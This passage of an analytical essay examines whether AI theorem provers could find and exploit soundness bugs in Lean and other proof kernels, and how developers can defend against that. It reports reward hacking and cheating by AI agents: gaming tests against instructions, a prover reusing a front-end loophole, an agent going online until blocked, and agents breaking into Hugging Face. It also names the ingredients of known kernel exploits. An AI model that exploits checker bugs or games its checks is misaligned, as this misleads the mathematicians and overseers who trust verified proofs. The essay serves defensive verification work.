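These finds may be weak evidence about a prover that is only trying to prove theorems, because a bug hunter works backwards from a fault to an input that triggers it, while a prover works from a statement toward a proof. Lean's developers make a similar point about Selsam's three bugs, which need deliberately constructed input. They say the bugs matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, but not to a project that only elaborates its own code.

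Compilers offer some evidence on this objection. For years researchers have tested them by fuzzing, which means generating huge numbers of random programs and looking for ones that the compiler translates wrongly. Fuzzers find many bugs this way, and compiler developers have sometimes asked whether those bugs matter to anyone else. Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019) tried to answer this in *Compiler Fuzzing: How Much Does It Matter?*

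The researchers studied 45 bugs in the C and C++ compiler Clang/LLVM that its developers had already fixed. Four fuzzers had found 27 of them. The other 18 came from users compiling real code or from attempts to verify parts of the compiler formally. For each bug, the researchers compiled 309 packages from the Linux distribution Debian, more than 10 million lines of code, and checked whether the faulty code took effect. They then compared the compiler's output with the repaired compiler's and ran the package's own tests where the two differed. They also read some of the differences by hand.

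Almost half of the 27 fuzzer-found bugs changed the compiled output of at least one package. But the change usually affected a tiny part of the program, and the affected packages' tests failed only twice. The 18 bugs found in other ways took effect less often and caused one test failure. The researchers read some of the differences by hand, and found that each either had no effect on the program's behavior or mattered only in very specific circumstances.

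So a bug found with strange inputs can be real and still do almost no harm to ordinary programs. This supports the view that the kernel bugs of 2026 probably didn't spoil much in Mathlib. The evidence isn't perfect, because a package's tests may miss a wrong result, just as a mathematician may not notice an invalid proof of a true theorem. But the researchers also compared the compiled code directly.

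The comparison is much weaker for a prover. Nobody chose the 309 packages because the compiler mistranslated them. If Debian had generated a million versions of each package and kept only those on which the compiler gave a desired wrong answer, far more of the packages it kept would have contained a bug. A prover does something similar when it tries to prove a false statement.

### Can selection replace intent?

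A prover that keeps whatever the checker accepts can therefore produce the kind of construction that Lean's developers describe as deliberate, even without any plan to cheat. Lean's assurance about ordinary source code doesn't cover this case if the prover can also run metaprograms.

The chance that a prover finds an exploit unprompted depends on how many unusual choices the exploit requires. Suppose, with invented figures, that a prover makes any particular unusual choice once in 1,000 attempts. An exploit that needs one such choice will turn up about 1,000 times in a million attempts. One that needs five independent choices has a one in 10¹⁵ chance per attempt, so a million attempts have about a one in a billion chance of producing it.

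DeepSeek's `apply?` loophole was close to the first kind, because it needed only one tactic on a suitable goal. The Collatz exploit was closer to the second, because it needed a metaprogram, a phantom parameter, a projection with the wrong structure name and, in the published demonstration, a hash collision. A prover sampling blindly would almost never produce all of these together, and it would get no reward for producing only three.

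By contrast, an agent that can run code can test the parts separately. It can check whether the kernel accepts a meaningless argument in a certain position before it knows how to turn this into a proof of `False`. It can also read the kernel's source code. Stérin's hunt shows that a model can do this kind of work when someone asks for it and provides tips. It is an open question whether an agent stuck on a hard theorem would do it without being asked, because of the pressure to submit something accepted.

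Rocq's guard-check bugs can be triggered by combining far fewer pieces, so a prover that keeps rephrasing a rejected recursive definition could find one by chance. The MetaRocq developers found one, apparently by accident.

Published bugs make exploits easier for a prover to find. In Stérin's February experiment, the model went online when it got stuck, until he blocked its access. An agent with web access could find issue #14576, Brossard's working demonstration or the test files in Lean Kernel Arena, and would then only have to adapt what it found. If its checker was an older version, the known exploit would still work. OpenAI's agent turned an existing issue into two new exploits, although in that case the people running it wanted exploits.

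General evidence about AI agents makes this less reassuring. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) reports that current agents often write answers to fit the automated tests that check their work, or exploit the tests themselves, sometimes against explicit instructions. Software tests are usually much easier to fool than a proof kernel, so the report is better evidence of how often agents try to fool a checker than of how often they would succeed against a kernel.

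### Has a prover done it?

Leo de Moura, Lean's creator, reported in March 2026 that companies' AI systems sometimes try to cheat in this way. After the Collatz case, he wrote that more exploits would follow because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". By contrast, Breitner called the worry theoretical in his December post. He had not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to, and he said the apparent cases he knew of were publicity stunts.

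Both could be right. De Moura passed on what companies had observed in their own systems, most of which outsiders never see, while Breitner described cases he knew about himself. A system can also try to cheat without successfully exploiting the kernel, and de Moura's report includes no example that others can examine. Breitner's testimony is more recent and more specific, but its reliability depends on how much he knows about work inside the laboratories, where most of the training takes place.

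Some of the disagreement may also be about what counts as trying. DeepSeek's small model repeatedly used a fault in Lean's front end, though nobody had asked it to. It is hard to say whether the model tried to exploit anything, since training only made a successful habit more common. Counting only agents that set out to find a bug would exclude this case, but selection is most likely to produce cases of this kind.

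According to Lean's notes, the three bugs OpenAI reported came from adversarial testing, which implies a deliberate search. But one formal methods researcher points out that outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's models found some of them while training on theorem proving. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the prompts and transcripts. If even one of the bugs turned up during ordinary training, it would be the clearest evidence so far that a prover can reach a kernel bug unprompted.

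There is better evidence about what happens when an AI system proves a true theorem at great length. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean long. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative certified it a day later.

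*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that Lean's kernel and lean4lean both accepted all 175,187 modules when Sutherland replayed them. Nanoda and con-leche, a newer checker by Breitner, accepted the exported proof. Con-leche's log shows 1,468,418 declarations.

If any of these declarations had exploited a bug in just one of the checkers, another should have rejected it. With no rejections, the 3/n formula would limit the rate of such exploits to about one in 490,000 if the declarations were independent. The true limit must be much looser, because the declarations belong to one project, some come from human-written libraries, and an exploit like Kumar's, which several checkers accept, would go undetected. This is also a favorable case because the theorem turned out to be provable. A system that spent a month on a false statement would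 be under much more pressure to exploit a bug.

The proof did expose limits in some checkers. The versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, that came with Lean 4.36.0 neither accepted nor rejected it, because they didn't support one of its inductive types. The type was reflexive, meaning that one of its constructors takes a function whose results belong to the type being defined. A newer version of con-leche handled it. Lean4lean hit its default step limit in five modules, all on heavy kernel computations, and passed them when Sutherland raised the limit. None of these failures was a soundness bug, but the system exposed them while only trying to prove a theorem.

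### A bet on the next year

In September 2026 two people who work with formal methods, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether a flawed AI proof would fool experts. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator and is found to be flawed only after at least 48 hours of expert attention. At least two experienced Lean programmers must have spent time examining and discussing the proof, for instance because it claims an important result. The flaw can be a subtle bug in Lean, broadly defined, or a subtle mistake in the formal statement. The loser pays a charity chosen by the winner.

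Max, who has about eight years of experience with formal methods, argues that theorem proving is so attractive for reinforcement learning that companies will train heavily on it. He thinks such training consistently produces models that cheat, and he cites the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face as a reason not to assume that agents will behave. His work in computer security has taught him not to rule out exotic attacks, such as corrupting memory through the physics of the chip.

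Thomas, who writes and reviews metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative, agrees with much of this. He expects more soundness bugs and expects some capable model to cheat, but he is betting that people will notice in time. Lean's metaprograms let an investigator inspect a suspicious declaration in many ways, and one of these may expose an exploit that gets past the kernel. For example, the front end rejects the malformed type from the Collatz exploit if someone writes it out as ordinary source code, and Lean's viewer produces an error when a user tries to interact with the type.

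He adds that the tools for subverting Lean are easy to spot in source code, even when a language model writes the rest in an unfamiliar style. Comparator also exports a file that can't run code, so investigators can examine it safely. He worries most that a small exploit could go unnoticed in millions of lines of generated text.

The bet therefore won't settle whether provers find kernel bugs unprompted. Max could win because of a mistake in the formal statement, even if every kernel worked correctly. An exploit that a prover found unprompted also wouldn't count if someone noticed it within a day. Even the Collatz case would be hard to score. Kumar published on 25 July and Gopinathan identified the bug on 28 July, more than 48 hours later, but Max himself says that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could see that it cheated.

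## What can replace the restraint of human users?

Max and Thomas are betting on whether people will notice a flawed proof after the checkers have passed it. Developers can also act earlier by restricting provers to the kinds of input people have long sent to kernels, though this excludes some valid proofs. Or they can test kernels on unusual input before a prover sends any.

### Sending declarations back through the front end

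Many of the Lean faults of 2026 could be triggered only by a declaration that the front end would never have produced. The recipient of a proof can restore the front end's filter by printing each declaration as source text, parsing and elaborating it again, and keeping only what comes back. This would exclude the malformed type in the Collatz exploit. A short metaprogram could run the test on every declaration in a project and list the failures.

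Giving the kernel the re-elaborated copy is safer than keeping the original, because printing can hide irregularities. Hanson's malformed numeral, for example, became an ordinary number when Comparator printed it as text. The original would still contain the malformed numeral even if it passed the test.

The test would also reject many valid declarations, because Lean leaves out details such as implicit arguments when it prints terms, and the elaborator may fill these in differently the second time. Printing every detail avoids most of these rejections, but automated tactics can build enormous terms, and the elaborator is much slower than the kernel. A faster version would re-elaborate only the inductive types, about 1 per cent of Mathlib's declarations, and leave the proofs to the kernel. Both the Collatz exploit and the clash of `_nested` names needed an unusual inductive type.

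Re-elaboration can't help with faults that ordinary source text can trigger. The front end would let Rocq's unsafe mutual recursion through unchanged, and in 2021 it would have let through a division by zero. It might also let through some versions of the exploit of Lean's equality cache, since a user can type a constructor whose argument type is a computation.

### Forbidding code or leaving it behind

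A simpler rule is to forbid metaprograms in submitted proofs. This is a minor restriction on a benchmark, where a solver needs only the library's existing tactics, but a much larger one in a library, where `to_additive` alone generates thousands of theorems and authors define their own notation. The rule is also hard to enforce from inside Lean because a file can redefine what `theorem` does, so the check has to happen before any submitted code runs.

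Comparator instead keeps the code away from its kernel, which reads only the exported text. A metaprogram can still choose which declarations go into the exported file, but it can't access the memory of the kernel that reads it. According to The Lean Language Reference, users still need an external checker such as nanoda to guard against bugs that remain after the export.

Rechecking the library mainly takes time and disk space. Mathlib's export takes up 5.9 GB, and the official kernel needs about 34 minutes of processor time to check it. This is acceptable for a published result. A developer who trains a prover on thousands of candidates per round can't recheck the library for each one, so they have to trust a copy that somebody has already checked.

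### Making the kernel refuse more

In version 4.34.0, Lean's developers made several changes that only make the kernel reject more, so its earlier record still counts.

Change #14808, the check on recursors, is the least disruptive. The kernel derives recursors itself, so people and provers don't write them and had little reason to check them. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026), the new check "rejects only declarations that were already malformed", so no valid proof should fail because of it. But the kernel runs this check with its own test for definitional equality, so a fault in that test could make both the recursor and the check wrong.

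The 128 MB limit on numerals (#14849) causes Lean to reject some valid proofs. Users can raise the limit with the environment variable `LEAN_NAT_MAX_SIZE`, so two people with the same version of Lean can get different verdicts on the same proof. Other checkers also have trouble with large numbers. One test in Lean Kernel Arena contains a valid proof that requires the kernel to shift a number by a huge amount, and 13 of the Arena's 36 checkers crash, time out, give up or reject the proof.

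Making a checker stricter can also make its disagreements with other checkers harder to interpret. One Arena test with no correct answer contains a nested type that mentions itself with changed parameters, which #14582 forbids. The official kernel rejects the type, while nanoda and lean4lean accept it. Anyone who treats every disagreement as a sign of a bug will therefore get false alarms.

### Translating complicated types into simple ones

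Removing features from a kernel also narrows its job. Carneiro writes that nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's C++ kernel during its entire release history. That kernel had no built-in support for nested inductive types, which Lean 4 added later. This is only weak evidence for the simpler design, because Lean 3's input came almost entirely from people.

A tree whose nodes hold lists of trees shows what taking out the feature involves:

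```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

The same data fits into two ordinary types that refer to each other:

```lean
mutual
inductive Tree where
  | node : Trees → Tree
inductive Trees where
  | nil : Trees
  | cons : Tree → Trees → Trees
end
```

Lean's kernel makes this translation internally, and the Collatz fault was in that code. If a separate program translated the types instead, a much simpler kernel could check the result. The translator would need little trust, because a mistake in it would usually produce something the simple kernel rejects. But someone would still have to check that the translated theorem means the same as the original.

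lean-inductive-models, a tool by Breitner, is a step in this direction. It catches both of the exploits that OpenAI's agent built from the cache fault. On Lean Kernel Arena it gets every test with a known answer right, and it takes 36.0 minutes to check Mathlib, compared with 33.7 for the official kernel. The price can be much higher on unusual input. One small test of records that are propositions takes the official kernel a tenth of a second, and lean-inductive-models takes 129 times as long.

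### Testing kernels on invalid proofs

People rarely send a kernel a proof it should reject, so the Lean Kernel Arena tests checkers on deliberately invalid proofs. In the round that includes Lean 4.35.0, it runs 36 checkers, some of them variants of one another, on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Another 30 tests are corner cases with no required answer. *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026) reported five checkers in February.

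Of the 97 invalid proofs, 47 belong to a tutorial that covers Lean's type theory one feature at a time. They contain basic errors, such as a theorem that cites itself as its proof, two declarations with the same name, or a projection out of something that isn't a record. Eight more are wrong versions of the speed tests. The other 42 target particular weaknesses, and 15 of these have names that refer to recursors. Several reconstruct known exploits, including the phantom parameter, the clash of `_nested` names and the inconsistent equality cache.

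Because the correct verdict is known in advance, someone notices every wrong acceptance. This makes d equal to 1 in the 3/n formula, which is almost never the case for ordinary proofs.

The table shows some of the results. The times are processor time, which the Arena calculates from the number of instructions a checker executes.

| Checker | Written in | Invalid proofs accepted, of 97 | Valid proofs not accepted, of 150 | Time to check Mathlib |
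|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | Rust | 0 | 0 | 1.1 min |
| nanoda | Rust | 0 | 2 | 16.0 min |
| con-leche | Lean | 0 | 6 | 17.0 min |
| official | C++ | 0 | 0 | 33.7 min |
| lean-inductive-models | Lean | 0 | 0 | 36.0 min |
| lean4lean | Lean | 0 | 7 | 40.3 min |
| nanoclo | Rust | 2 | 1 | 8.4 min |
| vow-lean-kernel | Vow | 2 | 34 | did not finish |
| rpylean | Python | 4 | 2 | 1.6 min |

rpylean is the clearest example of how little a record on valid proofs shows. It accepts all of Mathlib and the eight other large developments in the suite, and it also accepts four proofs it should reject. In one of them, a declaration uses a constant with the wrong number of universe levels, which Lean's front end wouldn't produce. Someone who had judged rpylean by Mathlib alone would have found nothing wrong.

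Caution doesn't guarantee soundness either. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes a checker that declines whatever it doesn't yet support and is "sound-by-construction on what it accepts". The checker fails to accept 34 valid tests but still accepts two invalid ones.

A perfect score has limits too. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* notes that the Arena can't distinguish nanoda's rejections from its other failures and reports them all as rejections, so some of nanoda's correct answers on invalid proofs could be crashes. More importantly, the suite is public and developers repair their checkers until they pass. The official kernel wrongly accepted the test for the equality cache until its developers fixed the fault in August 2026. The kernel's score of 97 out of 97 is good evidence that known faults are gone, but much weaker evidence about unknown ones. The tutorial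 tests also test features one at a time, while many of Rocq's bugs required two or three together.

Developers could also generate strange declarations automatically, as compiler fuzzers generate programs. It is hard to know the right verdict for each one, but with 36 checkers available, developers can compare the checkers' verdicts and have an expert examine only the declarations on which they differ. This method misses any fault that all the checkers share, and experts would also spend time on harmless disagreements like the one about changed parameters.

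### Why separate checkers fail together

If two kernels each accepted one invalid proof in a million, and their failures were independent, only one invalid proof in a trillion would get past both. A well-known experiment tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two American universities write 27 versions of one program from the same specification. The program decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version ran on the same million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than one input in 100. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions should have failed together on about 126 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight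 versions failed.

The students had worked separately, but some inputs, such as points that lie on one line, were hard for many of them. A second version still helped, though about ten times less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. The factor of ten doesn't carry over from small student programs to kernels, but some inputs are probably hard for many kernel developers too.

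Some proof checkers share code or faults as well as a specification. Lean4lean inherited the Collatz fault from the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"* describes a fork of nanoda that represents variables differently. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"*, the developer states that kiota is not a nanoda fork. Kiota also derives some facts about recursors that other checkers copy from the exported file. This removes a weakness those checkers share, because they can inherit an error or deliberate falsehood in the file.

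Even a kernel written from scratch has to follow a description of Lean's rules. Where no description is complete, its developer is likely to copy the official kernel's behavior. Nanoda shares no code with the official kernel, yet both accepted the proof that projects data out of a proposition (#14807).

The Arena's results contain a similar cluster. Nine of the 36 checkers accept at least one invalid proof, making 29 mistakes in total. Six of these are on a single test, which covers the computation rules of recursors for nested types. If the mistakes had fallen on the 97 tests at random, the chance of so many on one test would be well below one in 10,000. Some of the six checkers that fail this test are variants of the same program, which explains part of the cluster. Much of the rest is probably because nested types are hard to implement correctly.

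Faults that kernels share matter more when a machine searches for proofs. If a prover gets credit only when two kernels both accept its proof, the only false proofs that get credit are those that both kernels wrongly accept. Whether any such proofs exist matters more than how rarely they come up in ordinary use. Kumar's "disproof" showed that they did exist for the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda.

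Adding a third or fourth checker shrinks the overlap, and speed is no longer much of an obstacle, since nano-lean checks Mathlib in about a minute. But requiring every checker to agree means losing more valid proofs. Lean4lean rejects two of the Arena's nine large developments, and nine of the 36 checkers fail to accept one called navier-stokes-euler. A kernel from another family, or one that uses a different method, as lean-inductive-models does, should remove more of the overlap than another fork.

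The HOL systems are separately developed programs that can check one another's proofs. Davis and Myreen describe OpenTheory, a format that HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL can use for this, though in 2015 the method still worked poorly on proofs of tens of thousands of lines.

### Checkers that come with a proof

Tests and second checkers reduce the number of bad inputs that get through, but they can't show that there are none. A proof about the checker can. The theorem to prove has the form

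for every input x, if the checker accepts x, then x is a valid proof

A soundness theorem for a proof checker covers every input, including declarations generated by a metaprogram or found by a search on its millionth try, while a test covers only one. If the theorem holds for the program that actually runs, no input can make the checker accept an invalid proof, regardless of who submits inputs or how often.

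Davis and Myreen proved a theorem of this kind for their prover, Milawa. Milawa's kernel is 1,700 lines of Lisp, and it can replace its proof checker with a more powerful one after the current checker has accepted a proof that the new one is sound. Milawa does this repeatedly at startup, adding operations such as rewriting until it can check whole tactics directly. Using HOL4, Davis and Myreen proved the three claims on which trust in a prover rests, about the logic, the source code and the runtime. Together these show that the system can never accept "true equals false", however anyone uses it. The user interface is deliberately outside the theorem and lets people skip proofs and add axioms, but the verified program then checks the finished proof from a file.

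The guarantee depends on a model of part of the x86 instruction set, on a real processor that behaves like the model, and on 200 lines of unverified C that allocate memory and start the program. It also depends on HOL4 having checked the proof correctly. HOL4's good record with human users is relevant evidence for this last point, because Davis and Myreen wrote their proof in good faith and gave HOL4 the kind of input people usually give it. That record would be weaker evidence if a prover had found the correctness proof by search.

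Candle, a version of HOL Light that Kumar wrote with Myreen and others, applies the same approach to a system people already use. Its developers proved in HOL4 that every theorem its machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. The theorem also covers the programs that users write inside Candle, which are similar to Lean metaprograms. This should rule out tricks like the five-line proof of `False` that Adams said he could enter in HOL Light. The result still depends on a model of the processor and on the assumption that a suitable set theory exists to give the logic its meaning. The main drawback for other communities is that Candle checks HOL's logic, so it can't check Mathlib without a translation.

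Results for Rocq and Lean cover less because their kernels do more. MetaRocq includes a proof, written in Rocq, that a type checker for most of Rocq's core language accepts exactly what MetaRocq's formal specification allows. The published proof leaves out modules, one of Rocq's two mechanisms for flexible universe levels, and the rule that a function equals a wrapper that only calls it. It takes the guard check as given and doesn't model the fast evaluators. At least 20 of the 49 fixed bugs on Rocq's list were in modules or the fast evaluators, which the theorem doesn't cover. The proof also assumes that computation in Rocq's logic always ends. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency.

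Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean so that he could prove things about it in the same way. He and other contributors have formalized much of Lean's type theory and are proving that the checker follows it. The proof isn't finished, and nested inductive types are among the last large parts missing. For a declaration like the one in the Collatz exploit, the only assurance lean4lean offers therefore comes from its tests and its resemblance to the official kernel.
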